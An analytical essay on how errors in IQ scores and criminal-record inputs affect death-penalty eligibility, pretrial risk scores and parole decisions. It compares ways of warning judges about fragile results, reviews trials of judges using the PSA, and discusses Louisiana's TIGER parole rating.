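| Same shared error, and norms inflate scores by 3 points | 71.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 22% |

Alabama's argument therefore works well if the errors are independent, but five similar scores alone don't show that they are. Scores from different examiners using different tests over many years would probably share less error than scores from one examiner who gave the same test five times.

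The probabilities in the table don't account for prior knowledge about the population. For someone drawn at random from the general population, accounting for it would raise the estimates by about half a point and reduce the last two probabilities to about 0.7% and 15%. But people who take several IQ tests are not a random sample, since schools and courts often test people they already suspect of having a disability.

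None of these probabilities is above 50%. If errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, uncertainty alone can never make it more likely than not that someone with an average above 70 has a true IQ below 70. That would require a downward correction, here of more than 4.6 points. The size of the standard error matters because under *Hall* a defendant like Smith can introduce other evidence. If the burden of proof applied to the scores alone, it would hardly ever help him.

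### What everyday functioning can prove

The main disagreement about Smith was over how to use that other evidence. The trial court had relied partly on his difficulties with school, social life and living independently. Alito thought this repeated the mistake in *Moore*, because the judge had used them to place Smith's IQ in the lower part of the range. The appeals court had also concluded that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or below, but Alabama required him to prove that it was.

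Sotomayor replied that the judge had not adjusted any score. The trial court had accepted the full error ranges and weighed them with the other evidence, as the earlier decisions required. It had also found that Smith met the burden of proof. An appeals court should overturn such a finding only if it is clearly wrong, and she thought this one was at least plausible.

They disagreed partly because they were describing different groups of people. If the law protects people with a true IQ of 70 or below, everyday functioning matters to the first requirement only as indirect evidence about IQ. If it protects people with a condition that IQ tests measure imperfectly, everyday functioning is direct evidence of the condition. Professional bodies take the second view. The first view is a natural reading of Alabama's definition, which has "an IQ of 70 or below" in brackets after "significantly subaverage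 intellectual functioning". But the state's appeals courts have also held that no single piece of evidence is conclusive.

Even on the first view, evidence about everyday life could be statistically relevant. Suppose, hypothetically, that a certain pattern of difficulties is four times as common among people with a true IQ below 70 as among people just above it. Evidence of that pattern would raise a 22% chance that a defendant's IQ is below 70 to about 53%, but it would raise a 1.5% chance to only about 6%. The court's assumptions about shared error and outdated norms could thus determine whether the other evidence changes the result. But nobody in the case had estimated how much more common such difficulties are below 70, and a judge who guessed would be making the kind of adjustment that *Moore* was meant to prevent.

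### What the rulings mean for algorithmic scores

These decisions interpret the ban on cruel and unusual punishment and apply to a category of people the Constitution protects from execution, so they do not require courts to attach an error range to a risk score. *Hamm v. Smith* did not even settle how to combine IQ scores.

*Hall* also differs from most pretrial cases because Florida used the score to prevent a court from considering anything else. A judge who receives a PSA score can still consider the rest of the evidence and disagree with the recommendation. The reasoning in *Hall* would be more relevant to a law that made release depend automatically on a score, or to an agency that refused to hear evidence that a score was wrong.

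The Supreme Court could also rely on published standard errors. A defence lawyer arguing that a PSA score of 4 was within measurement error of a 3 would have no equivalent figure, because the PSA's scoring manual gives no error rates for its inputs. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who challenged his COMPAS assessment, did not even have the weights used to calculate his score.

The argument about shared error applies directly to algorithmic scores. If a county ran three risk tools on the same criminal record and all three rated a person as high risk, their agreement would be weak evidence that the record was right, because a conviction that belonged to someone else could raise all three scores. However, a court can often find out whether a conviction belongs to the defendant by checking the original court file, whereas another IQ test only produces another uncertain score.

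## What should a decision-maker be told, and what should happen next?

A clerk will pull the original court file only if somebody knows the result depends on it. A court can report a fragile result by printing the category with a warning, giving a range of scores, listing the inputs that would change the category, or withholding the category.

### Four notices for one defendant

Take the 24-year-old scored by the invented pretrial tool, whose result is just above the cutoff and has a flip probability of 25%. A category with a warning might look like this:

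> The model classifies this person as at high risk of missing court, but the result is close to the cutoff, and nobody has checked the record behind it. There is about a 1 in 4 chance that a corrected record would give "low risk".

This notice is short, but a busy judge may remember only the first two words. It also doesn't tell anyone what to check. If most printouts carried a caution, judges would soon stop reading them, so a court should print one only when the flip probability is above a chosen threshold.

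A range of scores gives more detail:

> The estimated risk of missing court is 55%. Allowing for errors in the record, the figure is probably between 40% and 69% (95% range). People at 50% or above are classed as high risk.

The range comes from the same 15 possible records as the flip probability. Dropping the most extreme 2.5% at each end gives scores from −0.4 to 0.8, or risks from 40% to 69%. Readers can easily misuse these figures. Someone who assumed every value in the range was equally likely would put the chance of a risk below 50% at about a third, when it is a quarter. A cautious judge might look only at the 69% and treat doubt about the record as a reason for bail. The range also leaves out model uncertainty, although many readers would assume it covers everything.

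The third notice names the entries:

> This person is classified as at high risk of missing court, based on three convictions (May 2021, August 2022, February 2024) and one missed court date (June 2024). If any one of these entries is false or belongs to someone else, the classification would change to "low risk". Further convictions or missed dates would not change the high-risk classification. Nobody has compared the entries with the court files.

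A defendant can answer this notice with a claim that a clerk can check, such as "I was never in court in August 2022," whereas nobody can answer a range. The notice requires only the tool's weights, not error rates, so a court could produce it for the PSA today.

Finally, the court can abstain:

> The tool assigned no category because the record is too uncertain to class the defendant as high or low risk. A clerk will check the convictions and the missed court date against the court files by 2 p.m. today. If the clerk has not finished before the hearing, the judge will decide without the tool, and the missing category must not count against the defendant.

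Most of this notice covers what should happen next, because "no category" alone would leave the judge with the same unchecked record and less help in reading it.

The third notice seems best for routine use, with abstention when the flip probability is too high and a check is possible. But the notice only works if it reaches someone who can spot the mistake. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utah's PSA printout already lists the nine inputs and the events in the person's history behind them. A court there could add the single changes that would alter the result. However, Utah judges make the first bail decision from files on a screen, without a hearing. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever they find in an online search of the person's criminal history. No defendant or lawyer is there to point out that a conviction belongs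 to a cousin, so the notice would also have to go to the defence, with a quick way to reply.

### Three published proposals

Researchers have proposed other ways to warn judges about unreliable scores. The three below rely on how similar people behaved or how often a label is right. None accounts for errors in the inputs, so none would detect the problem with the 24-year-old's record.

Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee proposed the Handoff Tree in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), after studying the use of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in San Francisco. They objected that the PSA gives no indication of confidence in its predictions, although it can't be equally reliable for everyone. The Handoff Tree is a decision tree that sorts previously released defendants into clusters using a series of questions. For a new defendant, it finds the matching cluster and reports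 what happened to the people in it. If their outcomes were too mixed, it makes no prediction and leaves the decision to the judge.

Their toy example is a tree that uses only age and the number of earlier missed court dates, and it never recommends release or detention. Defendants with four or more missed dates are "high risk", with a stated false positive rate of 60%, meaning that 60% of the people in that cluster did come to court. Defendants under 33 with no missed dates are "very low risk", with a false negative rate of 13%. Those under 33 with one missed date go to the judge, who can ask why they missed it and whether something simple, such as a bus ticket, would prevent another.

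Printing the error rate beside the label is a good idea that doesn't depend on the tree. Faddoul and colleagues calculated that in Kentucky, 26% of released people with a missed-court score of 5 and 32% of those with the top score of 6 failed to appear. A judge who reads "6 out of 6" might well expect a much higher figure.

The rule for passing cases to the judge is unclear until someone decides which risks count as middling. In the toy example, 40% of the "high risk" cluster missed court. If half the people sent to the judge had missed court, they would have been riskier than the people labelled high risk. Their rate has to lie between 13% and 40% for the labels to be in order, so the tree hands over cases of middling risk. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are value judgements about how many harmless people a society will jail to prevent missed hearings and crime.

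Smaller clusters let a decision-maker compare a defendant with more similar people, but their error rates are less certain. A rate of 60% from a cluster of 15 people has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Faddoul and colleagues also suggest a "Handoff Forest" that combines many trees, which would reduce the jumps at cluster boundaries but make a result harder to explain to the defendant.

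The 24-year-old, who has one recorded missed court date, would go to the judge. If that entry is false, this person belongs in the "very low risk" cluster. The opposite error is worse. If the database has lost someone's missed court date, that person would get a "very low risk" label and a 13% error rate that describes other people. Faddoul and colleagues mention that staff make data-entry mistakes, but the tree does not account for them. Developers could fix this by simulating errors in the record and sending the case to the judge if the classification changed too often.

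In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) start with the example of a judge who doubts a risk score and must justify ignoring it. Their measures describe the training data instead of the model. The measures indicate whether the data contain enough people like the person being scored, and whether those people had similar outcomes.

A program answers the first question by finding the defendant's nearest neighbours in the data, say the ten most similar people, and measuring the distance to the furthest of them. It does the same for everyone in the data set and ranks the defendant's distance against theirs. In the paper's worked example, with ten records and two neighbours each, the new case is further from its neighbours than nine of the ten records are from theirs, so its rank is 0.9. An expert has estimated that about 20% of the records are outliers,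 give or take 10 percentage points, so the boundary between ordinary records and outliers is around 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The new case is one standard deviation beyond that boundary, so the probability that it is an outlier is 84%.

A second probability measures how mixed the neighbours' outcomes are. If P is the probability of being an outlier and Q the probability of being in a mixed neighbourhood, the two warnings are

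strong distrust = P × Q

weak distrust = P + Q − P × Q

The strong measure is high only if both problems are present, and the weak one is high if either is. When P is 84% and Q is 30%, strong distrust is 25% and weak distrust is 89%. In tests on several real and synthetic data sets, Shahbazi and Asudeh found that models tended to do worse on cases with higher distrust. They advise against relying on such predictions for critical decisions.

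The weak measure combines two problems that call for different responses. If there are few cases similar to the defendant's, the judge has a reason to set the score aside. If similar people behaved differently from one another, the score may be as good a forecast as anyone can make, and ignoring it would not make the defendant more predictable.

These measures could occasionally catch a bad record by accident. A 21-year-old whose record showed ten years of adult arrests would have no near neighbours, and the outlier warning should be high. But a record with one extra conviction usually looks like thousands of others. Anna and Ben had identical entries, so they would get the same distrust values even though only one of their records was verified.

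In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen proposes printing a label on reports that flag someone as a high risk for violence, because such flags are usually wrong. The label would state in plain words, for the judge, that the flag does not mean the defendant will be violent. It would add that a flag of this kind is right about 1 time in 9, that a court would have to detain 9 flagged people to prevent one violent offence, and that this is well below "more likely than not". Pollanen also recommends that courts stop using these flags to support high-confidence detention decisions when fewer than 20% are right, which amounts to abstaining for a whole category instead of for one person.

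"1 in 9" is easier to understand than an AUC of 0.65, but it assumes a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, so it isn't specific to the defendant or even to the court. A court that prints such a number should calculate it from local data. Even local figures could mislead if they combined very different groups. In Pollanen's model of uneven policing, flags were right 64% of the time in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one. If the groups were equally large, the combined figure would be about 20%, and a "1 in 5" label would be badly wrong for both. Pollanen recommends reporting performance separately by demographic group. This would reveal the difference, but judges might then treat two people with the same flag differently because of their group.

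### Do judges use what they are given?

A notice is useful only if it changes what people do. The best evidence on judges comes from randomised trials of the PSA. These trials varied whether judges saw the score but did not test telling them how uncertain it was, so they can only suggest how judges might respond to a notice.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether the judge received the PSA at a person's first hearing. Using preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to examine whether the decisions became more accurate.

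Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a person given cash bail would have behaved well if released without it. Randomisation partly solves this, because the share of people who would behave well if released without cash bail should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases more of those people in one group, that group must contain fewer people who received cash bail unnecessarily. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the groups, but not the total in either group.

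The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases either way. Seeing the PSA made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

There is reason to be cautious about proposals that rely on the judge to sort out the hard cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at how well the judge overrode the PSA and found no clear sign that seeing it helped. But following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because it would have meant more unnecessary cash bail. For new violent crime, their results favoured the judge alone over the PSA alone as long as an unnecessary cash bail decision was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed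 a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Passing a doubtful case to this judge was therefore probably better than following the PSA, but the judge would need new information to do better than before.

The Utah trial was larger, with 9,855 first arrests in four counties, and the PSA was more lenient than the judges. The trial's figures imply that, among people the PSA recommended releasing without cash bail, judges did so for about 28% of those whose scores they saw and about 20% of those whose scores they didn't see. Each group had more than 3,000 people, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how you weigh the harms. Imai and colleagues generally found more support for showing judges the PSA when they assumed that cash bail itself was more harmful.

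Even a printed recommendation left most decisions unchanged in both places, so a line of small print underneath it is unlikely to do more. A court that wants to measure the effect of the notice should randomise its form, which would require many cases. If a fifth of the defendants in a trial the size of Dane County's had fragile results, the standard error for them alone would be about 4.5 points, compared with 2.0 for all defendants. The trial would then have a good chance of detecting only effects of about 12 points or more. The court should also count how often someone corrected a record, because a notice can help by prompting corrections even if it doesn't change the judge's mind.

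### After an abstention

When a tool abstains, staff can verify the record, the judge can hear the person, or the court can apply a default. Verification should come first whenever the flip probability is high enough to justify the effort. A hearing is better for establishing facts that are not in any file, such as whether the person missed a court date because they were in the hospital. The court needs the default when there is no time for either.

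Suppose two counties each score 1,000 arrested people. One has good records and abstains on 5% of the people, while the other often merges files and abstains on 30%. If people are detained by default until someone checks, 50 wait in jail in the first county and 300 in the second. Even if the people in both counties behave identically, the second county holds 250 more because of its filing.

Defaulting to release, or to the less restrictive category, puts the burden of resolving an unclear record on the people who are able to resolve it. A prosecutor who wants a defendant detained can request an old court file, which the defendant can't do from a cell. The county would also have a reason to improve its records. Someone dangerous might go free because of a clerical error, so the default should replace only the tool's category. The judge could still consider the current charge and the other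 evidence, and detain the person if these justified it. The PSA's rules for unclear records already lean toward this kind of default.

A court can offer inexpensive help without waiting for a check. A text message about the next hearing is worth sending whether the risk of missing court is 45% or 55%. *Triage Score* points out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, so it doesn't identify the people whom an intervention would help. Some people would appear anyway, some would miss court whatever the judge did, and cash bail might make things worse for some. A court that sends everyone reminders and reserves bail for people with verified records reduces the harm a wrong label can do.

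Abstention isn't neutral even without a formal default. Utah's software could not produce a PSA for people whose out-of-state records it couldn't read, so in effect it abstained. These people were not in the trial, but its results give some idea of the consequences. Among people the PSA would have recommended for release, judges released 20% when they didn't see the score and 28% when they did. If the same pattern held for people with unreadable records, some of them got cash bail because of a software limitation. In Dane County, where the judge set cash bail equally often with and without the PSA, withholding it would probably have mattered less.

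Abstention can also widen differences in accuracy between groups, even as overall accuracy improves. The machine learning researcher Erik Jones and colleagues reported this in 2021 for classifiers that abstain on the cases they are least confident about. The gap widens when one group's mistakes are mostly near the cutoff and the other's are mostly far from it. The invented figures below assume the tool abstains for the 200 people closest to the cutoff in each group of 1,000.

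| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before abstention | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Wrong labels among the 200 withheld | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong labels among the 800 that remain | 20 (2.5%) | 160 (20%) |

The overall error rate falls from 15% to about 11%, but group B's rate doesn't change, and the gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 17.5. Something similar could happen in pretrial data if most of group A's errors are single mistyped entries and many of group B's come from merged files, which can add several convictions at once and push a score far past the cutoff.

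Abstaining based on flip probability instead of distance would help if staff know which records are likely to be merged. The tool would then abstain more often for group B. Depending on the default, this could protect its members or keep them in jail. If the extra entries came from heavier policing and were accurate, the flip probability would be low and the tool would not abstain. Courts that use abstention should therefore publish, for each group, how often the tool abstains, how often the remaining labels are wrong, and what happened to the people without a label.

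### A score with nobody to warn

All of these notices are written for someone with discretion. In Louisiana, a risk score can prevent a prisoner from reaching that person. The score comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), a tool that the state corrections department and university researchers built to identify prisoners who needed counselling or training. In March 2024 the governor signed the Louisiana Legislature's *SB5* (2024), which made a low-risk rating from a validated instrument one of several conditions for parole. Prisoners must meet all of them, according to the Legislature's summary. The current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, still includes the rating.

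ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair who had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the scores between August and mid-December 2024. Seven experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

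The article describes inputs to Alexander's score that could be wrong, including work history, age at first arrest and past parole violations, but it doesn't report a miscalculation or give the score's distance from the low-risk cutoff. Alexander had violated parole from a 1994 conviction by drinking and breaking a curfew, and this weighed heavily against him. If an entry like that belonged to someone else, warning the parole board would be useless, because the case would never reach the board.

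Before the law changed, the board could question a score and weigh it against other evidence. In 2021 it heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. A board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, his warden spoke in his favour, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. His success doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend.

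Parole has since become much rarer. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that hearings had fallen from 1,785 in the two years before the governor took office to 714 in the two years after, and paroles from 858 to 185. The score is only one cause. The law also requires unanimous votes and three years without a serious disciplinary offence, and the governor has appointed five of the board's seven members. The board's director also says that many of the prisoners who were easiest to parole had already been released under an earlier law.

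For a score like this, the notice has to reach the prisoner before the rating takes effect. It has to list the entries the rating is based on and show which ones would change it if corrected. Someone outside the scoring office should have the power to correct an entry and restore the hearing. A letter may not be enough. Alexander left school in the fourth grade and can't read or write, so someone would have to go through the list with him aloud.
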